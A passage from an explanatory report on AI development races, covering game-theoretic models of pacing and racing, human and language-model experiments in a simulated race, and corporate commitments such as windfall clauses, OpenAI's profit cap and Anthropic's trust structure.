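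At 0.15 the firms are in a stag hunt. Racing gives them a 78 per cent chance of disaster within ten periods, and both would rather pace together, but a firm that expects its rival to race should race too. In the paper's example of this middle region, a slightly more capable firm slows down until its rival draws level. If the rival then paces, both are safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start.

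These firms do not face a prisoner's dilemma at any level of hazard. Each sees the other's speed and can match it at once, so they can sustain joint pacing whenever they both prefer it.

The high-hazard result is weaker than it may sound. If two firms are exactly level and one will never slow down, the other gains nothing by slowing, however high the hazard, because its rival's racing keeps the danger just as high. The racing strategy fails above 0.25 only because it also requires a firm to race when it is ahead, and a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by itself.

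Pacing also has to begin early, and the firms have to be fairly close. At a hazard of 0.15, the paper's formulas imply that a leader at the threshold will wait for a follower up to about 1.16 units behind, a wait of 2.3 periods. If the gap is larger, the leader races forever. Two level firms that have already passed the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 1.3 periods. If it would take longer, they race even under the pacing strategy.

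### Why faster safety research may not end the race

Faster safety progress brings the safe pace closer to full speed, so firms give up less by slowing down. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and the upper one from 0.25 to 0.10. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of 0.05, and the racing strategy is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15.

A higher hazard has a similar effect, since it makes racing less attractive without changing the value of pacing. Patience matters only if the hazard grows as firms move further past the threshold, because patient firms then give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race. With a constant hazard, the discount rate drops out of both cutoffs.

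The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β. Pacing and racing can therefore both be equilibria only because one firm's progress takes profit from the other. If β were zero, the profit a firm loses by slowing down would not depend on what its rival did.

With a constant hazard, fast enough safety research eliminates the racing equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.15, this happens once g exceeds 0.7. But a constant hazard means that the full danger appears as soon as capability passes the threshold. The paper also considers a hazard that starts at zero and equals κ times capability's distance above the threshold. Faster safety progress then makes racing safer as well, because racing firms move above the threshold at a speed of only 1 − g. At g = 0.99, they need 100 periods to get one unit above it.

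In the worked example, racing remains an equilibrium at every g below 1 if κ is 0.025 or less. If κ is between 0.01 and 0.025, sufficiently fast safety progress makes pacing an equilibrium too, but a firm that expects the other to race still has reason to race. Funding safety research can therefore make cooperation possible, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Threats, bargains and the chance of disaster

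The strategies described so far depend only on the firms' current positions. Firms could also respond to past behaviour, for example with the RAND model's threat to race permanently after any defection. This threat is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. It then sustains joint pacing if and only if both firms value pacing at least as much as racing at every point along the way. The result holds for any profit formula in which each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by at least a fixed proportion and a rival's progress never helps the firm.

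Firms that can react to past behavior may also cooperate in ways that are dangerous for everyone else. In the worked example with a hazard of 0.15, the two firms can take turns racing while the other waits, under the threat that any departure starts a permanent race. Each firm then expects more than 20 per unit of current profit, compared with 6.67 from safe pacing. The average is high because it includes a shrinking chance of surviving to collect enormous profits.

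Fudenberg and Koh also put a ceiling on the probability of disaster that holds in every equilibrium where firms' threats are credible. A firm can always pause, and its rival, which would lose its own profits in a disaster, then has a reason to limit the danger. This guarantees the pausing firm a minimum payoff. Each firm can take the other's guarantee into account, which raises the minimum further. An equilibrium with too much danger would leave the firms with less than that, so the total hazard up to any date t cannot exceed some amount Λ(t). The chance of disaster by then is at most

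1 − exp(−Λ(t)).

The proof requires a discount rate above α and safety progress faster than 1/2, but the worked example meets neither condition. The ceiling is also lower than the risk of a non-stop race only if the guaranteed minimum is higher than R(0). When hazards are low and firms discount the future heavily enough, a permanent race is the only such equilibrium.

### Hidden progress

Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough only months later. To represent this, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a new capability becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only after a lag of L periods. A firm that starts to race in secret can build a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival responds. The lead is permanent because both firms have the same top speed.

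At a hazard of 0.15, secret racing is worth

20 − 15 × exp(−0.05 × L)

per unit of profit. Without a lag that is 5, which is less than the 6.67 from pacing. With a lag of three periods it is about 7.1, so each firm would break away even though both prefer joint pacing. The lag has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The longest lag that still permits pacing depends on the hazard:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag that permits pacing |
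|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | None |
| 0.12 | 0.9 periods |
| 0.15 | 2.4 periods |
| 0.20 | 5.9 periods |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 0.25 or above, a firm doesn't benefit from racing alone even if its rival never finds out. Below that, firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance to outside evaluators. At a hazard of 0.15, cutting the detection lag from three periods to two would make pacing an equilibrium again. However, joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so transparency alone cannot get the firms to pace.

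In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot model, knowing rivals' capabilities is usually harmful because teams can use that knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that can respond to each other's actions can also use it to enforce restraint.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that faster detection can also do harm. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, both may stop immediately or both may race to disaster. Faster detection can then destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because each firm would rather wait a moment for proof that the other has stopped. If detection is faster still, stopping becomes an equilibrium again,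 because a firm that stops first can expect its rival to follow quickly. This problem is probably smaller for a firm that can resume development, because it loses less by stopping first.

The lag result also assumes that a system is harmless until its release. If a secret project could cause a disaster before then, the risk would come before the revenue. Racing in secret would then be less tempting, but the public would have less warning of a disaster.

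### How much depends on the assumptions

The model has only two firms. If a third firm at the frontier refused to slow down, the other two would gain nothing from pacing, because the danger depends on the most capable firm. Restraint can still be possible with more firms, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, there is a limit to how far two firms will go if each immediately sees the other stop, and Fudenberg and Koh say that the argument extends to more firms. Each firm that stops knows that the remaining ones will see it and stop in turn. This requires every firm to be rational and to know that the others are.

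A firm that is behind matters less, especially if its progress depends on the leaders. In the model, a follower can go at full speed whatever the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If followers lose speed when leaders slow down, a leader that slows down on its own gives up less than the model implies.

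The lag calculation assumes that a lead is permanent. Mint's opinion article *Data-centre slowdown* argues that even a company with a self-improving model might stay ahead for only a month or two, because competitors can hire its staff and find their own techniques. A lead that fades is worth less than a permanent one, so firms could tolerate a longer lag.

The economist Jason Furman doubts that most customers need the best model. In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), he says the best model matters for cybersecurity and military uses, but he compares other customers to drivers who have no use for a 500-mile-an-hour car. He adds that users can easily switch between chatbots. If capability matters half as much to profits, so that α is 0.25 and β is 0.15, the cutoffs in the worked example fall to 0.05 and 0.125, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15. Companies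 that expect the winner to take most of the market will still behave as if α were high.

The model assumes that both firms know where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass it. In practice they may disagree, and a single party that thinks the danger is small can set off a race, as in the RAND example.

They may also disagree about where the danger comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, disaster happens when capability crosses an unknown level, so the risk ends once everyone stops. Gan assumes that half of the risk at full speed comes from models already in use and half from training stronger ones. If standing still were completely safe, level firms in the worked example would accept a pause of up to about 3.9 periods, instead of 1.3, to let safety catch up. A firm that has already gone too far therefore has much more reason to stop if the danger lies only in the next model.

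**A disaster ends both firms' profits.** A firm that is behind or level with a racing rival therefore cannot protect itself by slowing down, as it could if a disaster ruined only the firm that caused it. Lost future profits are the only cost of a disaster that the firms count. At a hazard of 0.05, joint pacing would become more valuable than joint racing if a disaster also cost each firm more than about 6.7 times its current profit per period, but a ruined company could hardly pay that much.

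The worked example assumes that firms cannot affect safety progress. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, speed and safety compete for each firm's resources. If pacing freed enough resources to raise g from 0.5 to 0.6, joint pacing in the worked example would be worth 7.7 instead of 6.67, and it would be worth more than racing at any hazard above 0.08. But both firms benefit when the threshold rises, so each has a reason to leave the research to the other.

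More capable models may also change the speed of safety research. Gan's model allows for this, although his calibration holds the effect constant. If better models greatly speed up safety research, slowing down also delays some of the safety progress that firms are waiting for, so they have less reason to slow down.

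## Experiments with people and language models in a simulated race

The firms in the models so far calculate perfectly and care only about their own payoffs, but real people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how pairs of online participants behaved when each ran a company in a technology race. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that a person's general taste for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses the researchers chose after seeing these results, so it still needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

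### A race with a private risk

The task follows a race that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled mathematically in *To regulate or not*. In each round, both participants simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moves a participant's company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it forward 1.5 steps. Each company also earns a payoff each round in an experimental currency, with 100 units worth £2.

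| One round | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A plays Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ends with a probability of 0.2, so the average race has nine rounds. The company with the most steps then wins 100 units, or each takes 50 if they tie. Only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything it earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group) times the share of rounds in which the company played Unsafe.

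Each round, taken alone, is what game theorists call Deadlock. Playing Unsafe earns a company more whatever its rival does, as defecting does in a prisoner's dilemma, but here two companies that both play Unsafe also earn more (2 each) than two that both play Safe (1 each). Only the setback can make mutual safety the better result. The next table uses Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas to show what a company can expect from a whole race if both companies stick to one choice throughout.

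| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Lone Unsafe company | Lone Safe company | Both Unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Stag hunt |

The race would be a prisoner's dilemma at a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 per cent, and none of the three groups falls in that range. At 10 per cent, playing Unsafe isn't defection, because both companies are better off when both play Unsafe.

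A company that can vary its choices has a more tempting option, which is to play Unsafe only once. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. The company then finishes half a step ahead, with a 10 per cent risk of a setback. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × 110.4 = 99.4, compared with 59 if it always plays Safe. The penalty grows with every Unsafe choice, but one is enough to win the whole prize. Stigler's point about rare offences applies here too.

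### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the Prolific platform, of whom 340 finished. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions made from the second round onwards by 338 participants in 172 pairs. These participants chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a winner who played Unsafe at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything.

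The near-identical results at 60 and 90 per cent contradict the first registered prediction. For the second prediction, participants chose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a sure payment to a wide spread of possible payments. Their choice did not predict how they played.

In a direct comparison, people played Unsafe significantly more often at 10 per cent. However, the researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after the first results did not match their model, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent group. The difference in Unsafe play is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

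The exploratory analysis looks instead at what had happened earlier in the race. These are the results of its fullest version:

| Earlier event | Coefficient | Odds of playing Unsafe multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival played Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | 1.83 | 0.002 |
| Each step of lead over the rival | −0.296 | 0.74 | 0.048 |
| Participant played Unsafe in round one | 0.217 | 1.24 | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |

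The rival's last move has the clearest association with choosing Unsafe. For a participant who had just played Safe and would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe, the chance is about 65 per cent when the rival has just played Unsafe. But in the preregistered type of regression, which accounts for each pair's general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Some of the association may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

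The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both companies played Safe in the last round. When the participant played Unsafe and the rival played Safe, the coefficients add up to about +0.17, so being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play. In a simpler regression that assumes race position has the same effect in every situation, the effect is close to zero (0.065, not significant).

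Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to a fear of falling behind. The game's rules could also explain it. Only winners and tied companies can suffer a setback, so a participant who expects to lose risks almost nothing by playing Unsafe. A real company that is behind can still cause an accident, so it may have less reason to gamble than a participant in this game.

### Four strategies

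To interpret these choices, Fernández Domingos and Han simulate a population of 100 players who each follow one of four strategies. Players tend to copy others who earn more, so successful strategies spread, and occasionally a player switches strategy at random. The model records which strategies are most common in the long run.

| Strategy | First move | Later moves | Maximum risk at which it is most common |
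|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Safe | Safe | None |
| Always Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Below about 20% |
| Conditionally Antisocial Safe | Unsafe | Copies the rival's last move | About 20% to 60% |
| Conditionally Safe | Safe | Copies the rival's last move | Above about 60% |

Always Unsafe therefore wins in the 10 per cent group, Conditionally Antisocial Safe wins in the 60 per cent group, and Conditionally Safe wins in the 90 per cent group. The first two strategies usually lead to the same moves, because two players who open with Unsafe and then copy each other keep playing Unsafe. Always Safe fails even in the 90 per cent group, because a rival can win by playing Unsafe once.

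Conditionally Safe does well at 90 per cent partly because it benefits from the rule that protects losers. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, it plays Safe once and then Unsafe for the rest of the race, finishing half a step behind. After nine rounds it keeps 16.6 units at no risk, while the winner can expect 11.8. But when two players with this strategy meet, both play Safe throughout and can expect 59 units.

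*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that when players strongly copy success, the model predicts Unsafe play 99.2 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 98.0 per cent at 60 and 1.9 per cent at 90. The large predicted drop comes between 60 and 90 per cent, where people's behaviour did not change. Fernández Domingos and Han get closer to the human averages by making the copying very weak. In that version, a player has only a 62 per cent chance of copying someone who earns 50 units more, barely better than a coin toss. The fit is therefore poor evidence that people reason according to the four strategies.

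### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including both researchers from the human experiment, had seven language models play the two-player race. Each model played against itself and chose its move before seeing its rival's. The comparison covers 60 records of play per model and 340 from people. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent, and the three Gemini models between 73 and 83 per cent.

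The models also responded very differently to the maximum risk. The table gives rates of Unsafe play over whole races for five of them, and each figure is based on only ten races. The human rates start from round two.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100% | 100% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
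| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, playing Unsafe almost always at 10 per cent and almost never at 90 per cent. This happens to suit two copies of the same model, since mutual Unsafe play has a slightly higher payoff than mutual Safe play at 10 per cent and a far lower one at 90 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move. The rival's last move was the most useful predictor of human choices, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model with a similar pattern.

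People also varied much more than any one model. A clustering program sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and the human participants showed all eleven. Three cautious patterns covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's play, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. A simulated industry made up of copies of one model would therefore lack the mix of cautious and reckless players that an incentive scheme has to handle.

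Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. These produced 6,120 decisions.

| Rate of Unsafe play | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three players | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four players | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five players | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players rose, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players. If everyone plays Safe, each player earns 0.33 per round in a group of three, nothing in a group of four and −0.2 in a group of five. Each earns 1 more than this if everyone plays Unsafe. The experiment therefore cannot test the claim, found in several models of the race, that adding competitors is dangerous in itself.

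GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 19.7 per cent of the time when leading and 33.1 per cent when last. When its prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63.2 per cent) than when last (50.2 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect the order reversed because Unsafe moves put a player in the lead, so players that chose Unsafe more often were more likely to be leading. The same problem affects the human data, because nobody assigned participants to be ahead or behind.

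That description of the executive affected the models' choices more than anything else in the study. Among models given all six versions, Unsafe play was 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points higher with the most risk-seeking version than with the most cautious one. If a company lets AI agents make such decisions, the wording of the agents' instructions may matter more than the penalties they face.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22.2 per cent of the time and got expected payoffs right 16.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers presented the same game through different stories, it played Unsafe between zero and about 33 per cent of the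 time. A larger model may do better, but without the same test, its choices are weak evidence of how it weighs incentives.

### What the race can say about incentives

In most of the earlier models, a disaster harms everyone. Here a setback harms only the company that took the risk, so the experiments cannot show whether people would avoid risks to protect others. The winner already bears all the harm from its own carelessness, as it would under a perfect liability rule. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time, even at risks where both companies would have been much better off playing Safe. The prize is a likely reason, since a company that stays Safe can lose all of it to a rival half a step ahead.

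If each company instead received 50 units whoever won, and everything else stayed the same, cheating would bring less. In the nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a single Unsafe choice against a Safe rival would bring 54.4 units instead of 99.4, which is less than the 59 from staying Safe. At 60 per cent it would bring 56.4, also less than 59. At 10 per cent, however, a company that always played Unsafe could still expect 64.4. In this game, a severe penalty alone leaves a reason to cheat once, and sharing the prize leaves a reason to cheat if the penalty is small, but the two together make mutual safety stable.

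Fernández Domingos and Han kept the prize and the other rules of competition fixed, so they have no data on how people would respond to changes in them. The project that funded their work is described in Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, which includes plans to test forms of regulation on participants, including rewards and safety agreements. The July 2026 paper doesn't report any of these tests.

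## Company charters, profit caps and sharing the winnings

In the experimental race, a company that finished half a step behind lost the whole prize. A fine for carelessness doesn't shrink that prize. Some researchers and companies have instead tried to make winning matter less by having developers make promises before anyone knows who will win. These promises cover who gets the profits, who controls the company and when it should stop competing.

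### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract in which an AI company agrees to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. The threshold depends on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket.

| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Share given away |
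|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration. A company with profits of 2 per cent of gross world product would give away about a tenth of them. They found no company in history that had reached the 20 per cent bracket. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 per cent of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. The 1 per cent bracket exists mainly for legal and practical reasons, because a company that has already made small payments will find it harder to deny later that it meant to be bound.

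The money would go to "distributors", organisations that spend it for the benefit of humanity. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who these would be. They want the spending to be effective, accountable, legitimate to the public and acceptable to the companies, and suggest it should cover the whole world. Rival developers are not among the intended recipients, since the proposal's main purpose was to spread the wealth from AI, not to slow a race.

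O'Keefe and colleagues argue that such a promise would bind a company even if it received nothing in return, and American courts have traditionally favoured charitable pledges. Shareholders might object that the directors had given away their money. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a corporate donation has to be reasonable, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that judges should look at its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later brought him over $5.3 billion. The company had been worth about $100 million earlier that year, so the options looked excessive only in hindsight.

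The contract could close some obvious loopholes by counting subsidiaries' profits and the proceeds of any sale. Dealing with a breach is harder. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by a law student, recommends stating in the contract that the main remedy is a court order to perform it, since a company could otherwise argue that damages are enough. It also suggests promising a unique class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order delivery of something the recipient cannot buy elsewhere. Neither change helps if the winning company has become too powerful for a court to control, a risk O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge.

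### How much the winner has to give up

In the RAND example, coming first was worth 100 and coming second 20, and a party that accelerated alone gained 24 from better odds of winning but lost 10 by accelerating. Suppose two companies face these payoffs and the winner must give 10 per cent of its 100 to the loser. First place is now worth 90 and second place 30. The gap between them shrinks from 80 to 60, so the gain from accelerating alone falls from 24 to 18, which still exceeds the loss of 10.

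| Who receives the money | Share at which joint caution becomes stable | Share at which racing stops paying altogether |
|---|---|---|
| The loser | 23% | 40% |
| A charity | 47% | 80% |

At a share of 23 per cent, the gain from accelerating alone falls to 10, and any larger share turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A company that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate too until the share reaches 40 per cent, when first and second place are both worth 60.

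A donation to charity has to be twice as large as a payment to the loser to narrow the gap by the same amount, because it takes money from the winner but gives none to the loser. This is true however much the companies care about the charity, as long as they care equally. Under the illustrative brackets, even a company whose profits were a tenth of gross world product would donate only 18 per cent of them, which would leave the prisoner's dilemma in place in this example.

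Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reach a more hopeful result by adding the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model. They describe a company's attitude to the donations by a number d, which is 0 if giving the prize away is as good as keeping it and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader would otherwise choose safety level S, the smallest pledge that makes full safety its best choice is

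(1 − S)/(1 − d × S).

In the earlier example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the leader chose a safety level of 0.2. If d is 0.4, a pledge of 87 per cent of the prize raises that level to 1. The rival's expected payoff rises from zero to 0.52, and the leader's rises from 0.20 to 0.65 because it is now certain to collect a prize, though a smaller one. Companies gain more from such a pledge when the race is more dangerous. In Bova and colleagues' version, the clause applies only if every competitor signs, so no company puts itself at a disadvantage by signing first.

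Bova and colleagues also conclude that companies which sign early would rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead, but their formulas cast doubt on this. In their standard case there are two companies, µ is 2 and enmity is 0.5. If both pledge the whole prize and d is 0.4, the winner gets 0.6. A leader more than 0.3 ahead would get more than 0.6 without the clause. Leads that large occur about 72 per cent of the time, so the contract has to bind a winner that would rather not have signed.

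### OpenAI's cap and its promise to step aside

OpenAI had already tried a profit cap. It started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. O'Keefe and colleagues report that first-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* gives the same limit for Microsoft, which initially invested $1 billion. Microsoft could therefore have collected $100 billion before the cap reduced its returns. Such a cap doesn't reduce the incentive to race for a smaller prize, and if the prize is larger, investors still want the first $100 billion as soon as possible.

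OpenAI's 2018 Charter went further, at least on paper. It promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project", according to the text kept by AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Such a promise would help in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with full knowledge, because the leader can be more careful if its closest rival drops out.

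However, OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close it was to building AGI, and a company can easily find reasons to doubt both. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the schism between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models. In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles, which leave out the promise to step aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reports that they allow for periods in which OpenAI works with other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further, but OpenAI also reserves the right to change course. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praised competition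 for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

The profit cap lasted until investors objected to it. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company with no limit on profits. In October 2025 it reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed the change. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now owns about a quarter of the shares in a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose board must consider the interests of society as well as those of shareholders but decides how to weigh them. Two months after the agreement, Mint reports, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

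The foundation still shares in any success, and because it owns ordinary stock, it benefits long before profits reach historic levels. But its stake grows in value when OpenAI wins, and the other shareholders' gains are no longer capped.

### Anthropic's trust and its listing

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In June it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for a public share offering (Anthropic, 2026). Media outlets reported that trading was expected to begin in the second half of November. The final structure divides money and control among several classes of shares.

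| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% on general matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| N | Mostly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires them |

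The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, whereas each founder holds between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He also considers it a body for good governance in general rather than AI safety in particular. The trust gains power if the founders leave. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that if fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares are cancelled.

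The listing therefore brings in public shareholders who cannot vote the founders out for slowing down, but it does little to reduce what slowing down would cost. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi puts Anthropic's cloud computing commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.29 billion. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Thezvi also reads Anthropic as saying that any pacing beyond admitting outside evaluators has to cover the whole industry.

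### Why rewards for speed can crowd out safety

A listed company reports its revenue every three months, but it has no comparable figure for the safety of its next model. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this kind of imbalance by modelling an employee who divides effort between tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If working harder on one task makes the others more burdensome, a reward for the measurable task draws effort away from the others. The employer may then do best to pay a fixed salary with no bonus, provided the employee would do some of each task without one.

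Take a head of research who puts s units of effort into speed and t units into safety, at a personal cost of s²/2 + t²/2 + st/2. Because of the last term, each task becomes more tiring as she does more of the other. Professional pride makes a unit of either task worth 6 to her, and the company pays a bonus of b for each unit of speed. She adds effort to each task until one more unit costs her as much as it brings:

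6 + b = s + t/2 for speed, and 6 = t + s/2 for safety.

The last column of the table assumes that a unit of safety is worth 3 to the company and a unit of speed is worth 1, before it pays her.

| Speed bonus | Safety bonus | Speed | Safety | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

She cares as much about safety in the third row as in the first, but the bonus makes speed so valuable to her that she has no effort left for safety. Each extra unit of bonus adds 4/3 of a unit of speed and removes 2/3 of a unit of safety. The bonus therefore does harm whenever a unit of safety is worth more than twice as much as a unit of speed.

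Shares and stock options work like a bonus for whatever raises the share price. Investors' expectations can be high; thezvi writes that Anthropic's revenue growth of 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 "was not good growth". At a company that deploys AI, a product manager whose bosses judge her on launch dates and sales is in the same position as the head of research.

Paying for safety as well, as in the last row of the table, works only if the company can measure safety properly. A bonus for completing tests encourages easy tests, and a bonus for having few incidents encourages people not to look for them. Measurable safety work then crowds out the rest, just as speed did before.

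Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests two other remedies. The company can weaken the reward for speed, as a profit cap roughly does for investors if it is low enough to matter. Or it can separate the jobs, leaving safety decisions to people whose income does not depend on speed. Anthropic's trustees fit that description, although they do not run the company day to day. The problem is also smaller where safety and speed support each other. If customers refuse to buy unreliable models, for example, a revenue target gives staff a reason to work on reliability too, though perhaps not on dangers to outsiders.

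### Promises made early

The best argument for all these structures is that they cost a company little to accept while large profits are still unlikely and far off. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it earned that much, it would owe about $488 billion a year, but at a 10 per cent annual discount rate the promise costs only about $650 million today. If the same profits were five years away and the chance of earning them were 50 per cent, the promise would cost about $1.4 trillion, which few boards would accept.

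A promise can also bring immediate benefits. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38 per cent lower than companies with a poor one. That difference is large enough to warrant some caution, but AI researchers are scarce and some of them care about their employer's values. Staff and investors who joined because of a promise may also resist its removal.

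OpenAI's history shows how weak that resistance can be when a company needs money and new investors dislike the terms. Two attorneys general had to agree to the restructuring, but OpenAI could replace its principles on its own. A windfall clause would be harder to rewrite, since the distributors would be parties to the contract and could sue.

The people who run the company may also want to win for reasons that donating profits would not remove. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the windfall clause shares profits but not control over the technology. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit managers, who would end up with more effective wealth and power than under ordinary corporate governance. O'Keefe and colleagues do suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign. An executive who expects to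 help direct that much money might be more eager to come first.

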